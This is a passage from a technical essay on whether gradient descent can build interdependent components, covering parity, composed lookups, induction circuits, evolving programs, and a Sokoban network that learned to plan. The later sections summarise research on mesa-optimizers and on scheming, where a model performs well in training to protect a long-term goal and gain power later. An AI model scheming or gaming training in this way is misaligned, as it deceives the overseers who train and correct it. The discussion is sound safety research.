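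Later work on parity provides the partial payoffs in other ways. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes training in phases. In the first phase only one bit varies and the rest stay at +1, and each later phase frees one more bit. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) replaces such a sequence with a single mixture of easier and harder examples, which also works. A third option is to show the learner the running product of the relevant bits after each bit is multiplied in. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* reports an algorithm that, with these products, needs a number of examples proportional to k times the logarithm of the number of bits, even when some labels are wrong.

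The simpler products can also be separate tasks. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to compute the parity of two bits, the parity of two other bits, and the parity of all four. The network learned the tasks one after another, which they compare to falling dominoes.

### Chains of lookups

Parity has little in common with most of what a language model learns. A chain of lookups, in which the result of one lookup determines the next, is more like induction. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text in which John plays quarterback and the football game is on Sunday. To work out which day John plays, a model also needs the fact that a quarterback plays football, which isn't in the text.

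Their task, k-fold composition, alternates between these two sources of information. Each lookup uses a table that assigns every one of N items a different partner from the same N items. The tables in the text, σ₁ to σₖ, are new in every example. The hidden tables, π₁ to πₖ, never change, and the model has to learn them. Starting from item x, the answer is

σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

A half-learned chain does little better than guessing when it has several hidden tables, as this calculation illustrates (it is not a published result). Suppose there are five items, and the model reads the text perfectly but has only two of the five entries right in each hidden table. With k hidden tables, it answers correctly with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25ᵏ. That is 40 per cent for one table, 25 per cent for two and 20.3 per cent for four, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. With ten tables, the advantage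 over guessing is less than one in a million.

Wang and colleagues prove that a statistical-query learner trained only on chains of the full length k needs a number of queries or examples that grows exponentially with k, even though about kN log N examples contain enough information in principle. They also prove that a transformer can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in k and N if it trains on chains of length 1, then 2, then 4, and so on up to k. The first layer learns the hidden tables from the shortest chains. Each later layer learns to join two chains of the length that the layer below can follow, doubling the length, so a chain of 16 takes five layers.

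The transformer can also learn from all the lengths at once, because its layers still learn in order, from the bottom up. A layer above an untrained one receives only an even average of the whole text. That average contains no useful information in this task, though it contains a little in the labelling task. Each layer therefore starts to learn only once the layer below it works. The proof simplifies training considerably, for example by fixing the value weights in advance. Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with Adam. It learned four-fold composition from a mixture of 100,000 examples with chains of length 1, 2 and 4, but not from four-fold examples alone.

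Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studies chains whose links are all given in the text, such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?". A one-step chain is exactly the induction task. Muşat trained 64 transformers with one to eight layers to give only the final item of a three-step chain, and none learned to do this within the 10,000 training steps allowed. Another 64 were trained to give every item along the chain, and these learned chains of up to five steps if they had enough layers. Although the inputs were no easier in this second experiment, a transformer that could follow only the first step already got part of the answer right.

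The order in which the heads formed explains why this helped. In a 24-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on four-step chains, little happened for 450 passes through the training data. Then an induction circuit formed abruptly in layers 14 and 21. A head in layer 22 soon reused the circuit's output to take the second step, and heads in layers 23 and 24 added the third and fourth. The long wait was for the two heads that had to form together, since each later step needed only one new head. The last head took considerably longer to appear than the other additions, and Muşat suggests that it may have required larger changes to the existing circuit.

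### How much data replaces the easier examples

With enough data, a network can sometimes learn a chain of steps even when learning only part of it brings no benefit. Yao, Du and colleagues (*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, 2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on facts about invented people, such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert". The models then had to answer questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" without writing out the steps. Each step could use any of 20 relations. The table gives the smallest training set, among the sizes tested, that reached 80 per cent accuracy on new questions.

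| Steps in the question | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Needed after training on shorter questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (smallest size tested) | not applicable |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million | 100,000 |

Each extra step multiplied the data needed by about ten. Starting with shorter questions cut the number of four-step questions needed by a factor of 20, but the data needed still grew with each extra step.

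Extra parts make learning harder mainly by multiplying the alternatives that training has to distinguish before it finds a combination that helps. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two steps, the models learned four-step questions from the original 20,000. The chain was as long as before, but there were 400 times fewer combinations of relations.

Mixing short and long questions from the start helped only slightly, and four-step questions still required 2 million examples. This differs from Wang and colleagues' result, perhaps because their proof and experiments use a more regular task. Yao and colleagues found that when the short questions came first, the lookup for the first step formed early and later stages of training added to it. Easier examples may therefore help only if the network learns from them before it finds another way, such as memorisation,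 to reduce the loss on the hard ones.

Reinforcement learning raises the same problem when the reward depends only on the final answer. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that transformers solved the longest chains more accurately when the training data also contained short ones, even though the test contained no short ones. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned from worked examples and were then trained by reinforcement on problems with three to five parts. They improved if the worked examples had included two-part problems, but not if the examples had covered only the separate skills. Another study found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have, so this failure may depend on the set-up.

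It can also be hard to predict which partial solutions will help a network. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracked small transformers as they learned arithmetic and found that they often learned the higher digits of an answer before the lower ones, whereas people start with the lowest digit because of carrying. A mechanism that seems to have no useful partial version may have one that its designers did not consider.

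### Several circuits instead of one jump

In the labelling tasks described so far, the context contains the answer, and the network only has to find it. *Beyond Induction Heads* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder task, with three different assignments of labels to 64 classes of items. Each sequence shows four items with their labels from one assignment and asks for the label of another item. The network must work out which assignment applies and then recall the right label from its weights.

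A two-layer transformer with one head per layer learned this in three jumps, each of which coincided with a new pattern of attention.

| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer | What the network uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Attends to the item in question | Attends to the item in question | Only memorised labels, so it guesses between three assignments |
| about 75% | Attends to the labels in the context | Attends to the item in question | Memorised labels and the set of labels shown |
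| 100% | Combines each item with its label | Attends to the labels | All the pairs in the context |

The middle circuit works by elimination. In a simplified version with two assignments, the network stores two possible labels for the item. If every class has its own label and one candidate already belongs to another item in the context, the other must be correct. With K classes, this happens with probability 4 / (K − 1), and otherwise the network guesses between the two. The accuracy should therefore be 79 per cent with eight classes, 63 per cent with 16 and 56 per cent with 32, and the measured values agreed closely.

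The middle circuit thus becomes less useful as the number of classes grows. In the version with three assignments, networks with 128 or 256 classes went directly from the first circuit to the last. This is good evidence that an intermediate circuit forms only when it improves the predictions enough. It also shows that the final circuit did not need this particular intermediate.

The three circuits differ in mechanism as well as size. Between the second and third stages, the first layer stopped attending to the labels from the final position and started combining each item with its label, much as a previous-token head does. Gradient descent replaced part of a working circuit without a visible drop in accuracy. With two heads per layer, the jumps largely disappeared from the accuracy curve because one head specialised in memorised labels while another developed towards the full circuit, but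 the attention patterns still changed abruptly. As Minegishi and colleagues emphasise, a smooth accuracy curve is therefore poor evidence that there were no sudden changes inside the model.

### An experiment with evolving programs

Biologists have long debated the same question about complex organs. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested it with populations of small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate at random and compete for running time. Programs earned extra running time for performing certain logical operations on two strings of bits. The most complex operation, called EQU, outputs a 1 wherever the strings agree and a 0 elsewhere. The only logical operation built into the programs was NAND, which outputs 0 only if both bits are 1. EQU requires at least five NANDs in the right arrangement.

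| Operations rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| EQU and all eight simpler operations | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven of the simpler operations | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| Only EQU | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations cover every way of leaving one or two of the eight simpler operations unrewarded, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in all 36 cases, so no single simpler operation was indispensable. When none of the simpler operations earned a reward, EQU never evolved, although those populations went through more different programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million when every operation was rewarded).

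In one population that Lenski and colleagues examined in detail, the first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Replacing any one of 35 of them with an instruction that does nothing destroyed the operation. EQU still developed gradually, although its finished form alone would suggest that it could not have. Of the 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler operations, and all but one of the instructions that had evolved since the original ancestor were already present before EQU first worked. For the same reason, if removing any part of a trained circuit greatly reduces performance, that does not show that the part was useless before the circuit was complete.

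Gradient descent could be better or worse than this kind of evolution at building complex mechanisms. It calculates a slope for every weight, so it can respond to improvements far too small for random mutation to exploit. But evolving programs sometimes crossed a barrier by taking a harmful step, which gradient flow cannot do. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a mutation that had been harmful when it appeared one step earlier. In one of these cases, the mutation had more than halved the program's rate of reproduction.

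## What the case says about building an internal planner

A planner inside a network would choose its output by working out where each option leads. It would be a much larger mechanism than an induction circuit, with at least four parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a goal that ranks those consequences, a search that proposes actions and compares them, and a link that turns the best action into an output. Some researchers doubt that training could assemble all this. Their reasoning comes down to four premises:

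1. A planner works only if all four parts are present.
2. Each part is useless without the others.
3. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which follows an existing slope.
4. Parts that are useless separately provide no slope, so small steps cannot assemble them.

If all of these are true, training will not produce a planner, however useful a finished one would be.

### Who has argued this

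An unfinished forum post, *Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, comes closest to making the whole argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, compares training with natural selection, which optimised humans for reproduction but left them with goals of their own. According to the post, evolution could build search more easily than gradient descent can. Search is a loop that generates an option, scores it and repeats. Genes build neurons that fire repeatedly, while a transformer uses each weight only once between input and output, so it would have to learn the scoring step separately for every round of the loop. The post also argues that gradient descent adjusts each weight in a way that would help even if no other weight changed, and concludes that it does not tend to build "algorithmic structures with mutual dependencies between their components".

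The post's author abandoned this thesis for a time because of a paper in which simplified one-layer transformers seemed to run a form of gradient descent internally, but returned to it on the grounds that those transformers had been trained on very particular problems. Researchers disagree about whether language models do something similar, adjusting their activations from layer to layer the way training adjusts their weights. Another forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, disputes the evidence that they do.

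Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned algorithm that itself searches for good options according to some objective. They point out that, however useful such an algorithm would be, training has to find a path to it along which performance rises more or less steadily, but a large portion of the algorithm may have to exist before performance improves at all. They treat this as one of many considerations, and several of the others make mesa-optimizers more likely.

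*Scheming AIs* applies the premise about small steps to the narrower question of whether gradient descent would turn a model that already has goals into a schemer, which performs well in training to gain power later. In the section *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith discusses a model that wants gold coins within the current training episode. If it wanted gold coins over all time, it might seek high reward to protect that goal. But gradient descent could make this change gradually only if each small step towards the longer-term goal already raised the reward, and Carlsmith finds it unclear whether it would.

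Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection but does not rule out the transition, because a space with so many dimensions may contain gradual routes that are hard to imagine. The objection also applies only if gradient descent creates the long-term goal because scheming increases reward. A model could acquire such a goal for other reasons and start to scheme once it understood its situation. The example also does not show whether training could build a planner, because it begins with a model that already pursues goals.

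### Which premise fails

The following comparison with planners is an inference from the induction results, not a published argument. The induction circuit is a counterexample to the fourth premise. In the labelling task, neither the previous-token head nor the matching step lowers the loss without the other, yet ordinary training builds both from faint traces of them in the random starting weights.

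The forum post is right that gradient descent calculates each weight's change as if the other weights stayed fixed, but the post's conclusion doesn't follow, because training then applies all the changes at once. Suppose both weights in the two-weight model are 0.01. Doubling either one alone lowers the loss by about 0.0001, while doubling both lowers it by about 0.0003. Each change helps by itself, and the two together help more than the sum of their separate effects, so gradient descent needs no extra mechanism to coordinate them.

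The induction case is consistent with the premise about small steps. Nothing in the formation of induction circuits required a jump, and in the toy models with weight decay, gradient descent stayed at the useless solution whenever every small step away from it raised the loss. A planner would need a gradual route too. The first two premises are claims about planners, so evidence about induction circuits can't confirm or refute them.

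The induction circuit is not a planner, because it doesn't compare actions or rank outcomes. Olsson and colleagues considered whether in-context learning might rely on a hidden optimiser, and report that they "did not observe any evidence of mesa-optimizers." They reason that induction heads already seem to account for most in-context learning in small models, which removes one reason to suspect an optimiser there. The argument is weaker for large models, and they still regard in-context learning as an obvious way for hidden optimisation to occur in future.

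### Would a planner's parts be useless alone?

The second premise looks doubtful for most of the list. A world model helps a language model predict what happens next in a story, whether or not anything inside the network plans. Estimating how promising a chess position is can improve a player's choice of moves without any deep search. The link to the output is useful to any mechanism that recommends an action. All three could therefore develop first for other purposes, as previous-token heads did by helping with common phrases.

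The search is harder to account for, but it may also have an earlier use. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system that predicts humans has to reason about how they pursue goals, and could reuse that machinery to pursue goals itself. This is still a hypothesis, but it would apply especially to language models, because they learn from text that humans wrote.

Even without an earlier use, a weak search could help once the other parts exist. Suppose a network chooses between two moves by habit and gives the better one a 70 per cent probability. If a barely developed search adds just 0.1 to the better move's score, the probability rises to 72 per cent. The search only has to be right often enough that its corrections do more good than harm. If the world model is still poor, though, the search may favour the wrong moves, and gradient descent will suppress it.

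### Five ways in which a planner is harder

Once copying works, an induction circuit has only two parts left to learn together. A planner could have many more, because each item on the list would consist of several heads and MLPs, and the difficulty can grow enormously with the number of parts that must appear together. But the total number of parts matters less than how many must be added before the next improvement. A planner that looks one step ahead needs only one round of scoring. If that round already improves the output, a second one extends a working mechanism, much as single heads extended the chains of lookups. Having to learn each round of a loop separately then slows learning but doesn't prevent it.

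Planning may also be useful too rarely for a planner to form. The induction circuit fails to form when repetition is too rare or too unreliable. Repeated phrases are common in ordinary text, but most next words can be predicted without considering any future actions. In the two-weight model, if only one example in a thousand benefits from the pair, every slope is a thousand times smaller, and the parts take a thousand times as long to grow under plain gradient descent. Weight decay also prevents growth once λ reaches half the average benefit, and that threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.0005. But developers can make planning useful more often by training a network on games, programming problems or other tasks where foresight matters.

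An untrained planner would probably produce a much fainter signal than the average that an untrained attention head passes on. Its untrained search would rank an untrained world model's predictions by an untrained goal, so each stage would weaken the signal further. If four parts are multiplied together and each has a strength of 0.01, the slope for each is about 0.000001. If three of them are already finished, the slope for the fourth is about 1. So the faint initial signal is a serious obstacle for a planner that has to develop from nothing, but a much smaller one for a search added to a capable network.

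Search also takes a lot of computation. An induction head makes one comparison with each earlier position, but with four possible moves at each step, there are 1,024 possible sequences of five moves. A standard transformer does the same amount of calculation for every token, so gradient descent doesn't directly penalise longer computations, but heads and layers used for search are unavailable for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to favour ready-made rules over search. Carlsmith adds that schemers need extra computation to work out, for example, that doing well in training serves their long-term goal.

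A network that reuses its weights can repeat a loop without storing each round separately. Hubinger and colleagues note that recurrent networks can do longer computations because they apply the same weights repeatedly and carry information from step to step. The forum post excludes recurrent networks from its argument for this reason. A language model gets some of the same benefit when it writes out its reasoning, because it uses all its weights again for each new token. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search is attractive because a short procedure can replace a long list of rules. According to the post, this advantage disappears in a transformer that has to store each round of the loop separately.

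Finally, simpler solutions may earn most of the reward before a planner forms. Memorised word pairs can't predict an invented name, so an induction circuit can still improve predictions a lot. Good rules of thumb can come much closer to what a planner achieves, and whatever they get right no longer contributes to the gradient towards building one. In tic-tac-toe, for example, simple rules are enough for perfect play. *Scheming AIs* also raises the possibility that even highly capable AI systems don't need coherent, strategic goal-directedness.

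Rules of thumb work less well when situations vary widely. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, which measures optimisation in bits. One bit is enough to halve the number of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs, and divide the rest among N kinds of situation that each need a different strategy. The total available in each situation is

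(P − f(x)) / N + x

For illustration, let P be 1,000 and let each bit of search cost 50 bits of training.

| Kinds of situation | Bits per situation without search | Bits per situation with a 10-bit search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.5 |

With these figures, search is worthwhile once there are more than 50 kinds of situation. The model shows when a planner would be worthwhile, but it takes the resources the planner needs, f(x), as given. If many parts had to appear together, f(x) would be very large even for the weakest search, and training might never produce a planner. So the model addresses the objection about simpler solutions but not the one about assembly.

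### A network that learned to plan

One network appears to have overcome these difficulties in a small domain. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable.

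The network learned by reinforcement, which rewards successful actions, rather than by predicting text. It played 250 million moves in training. It is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate module for simulating the game. Before each move, it runs its three recurrent layers three times, using the same weights each time.

Bush and colleagues define planning as a process in which a network forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the results influence its actions. This definition does not require a separately stored goal, so a network can meet it without being a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term.

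To look for plans, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if ever, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, if ever. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that a layer holds for that square. These probes were far more accurate than similar ones given only the board, which suggests that the network had computed the information itself.

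When drawn on the board, the decoded directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network began with a short route that turned out to be blocked and replaced it with a longer one. It extended several routes at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Working from both ends can greatly reduce the number of routes to search. With four options per step, there are 1,024 possible five-step routes from one end, but only 16 + 64 = 80 partial routes when two steps are searched from one end and three from the other.

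Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five moves, which gave the network 15 extra passes of computation. The decoded plans became steadily more accurate during these passes, as one would expect from a search that improves its plan step by step.

The best evidence that the network uses these plans comes from interventions. The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' direction vectors to the activations to make the network plan the long route. With vectors for the player's own path, the network solved 90 to 99 per cent of levels by the long route, depending on the layer. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in about 30 per cent. Redirecting a box was harder and succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random vectors. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it consists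 mainly of individual examples.

Bush and colleagues also followed the first 50 million moves of training, with a checkpoint every million. At each checkpoint they measured how well probes could decode the network's plans, and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the network solved when it had five moves to think. The two measures were strongly correlated. The network benefited reliably from extra time only once its plan representations were sufficiently developed. It began to benefit at about the same point as it became able to use the time to improve its plans.

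That timing would fit parts that depend on each other, but also, equally well, a single part that has to reach a certain quality. The researchers did not hold parts of the mechanism fixed during training, as Singh and colleagues did with the induction circuit, so the results don't show which parts had to develop together. They also don't show whether the plan representations were useful before the search worked. They might have been, because knowing where a box should go next could help with the next push even in a network that does not search.

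The network is nevertheless a counterexample to the claim that gradient descent cannot build a planner. How far this result applies to language models depends on how much the network's task and architecture helped. Foresight matters in almost every level, so training often rewards it. The recurrent layers provide a loop that a transformer lacks. The network's internal layout also matches the board square for square, so it can extend a route by passing information between neighbouring squares.

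Recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network without recurrent layers. They found similar evidence in a recurrent network that plays a small version of Pac-Man, but leave open whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment. The difference in training method is becoming less important as developers now often train language models by reinforcement after training them to predict text. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained mainly by reinforcement to reason, which learned to correct itself as it worked through problems. But it makes these corrections in written text, so they are not evidence of a planner inside a single pass through the network.
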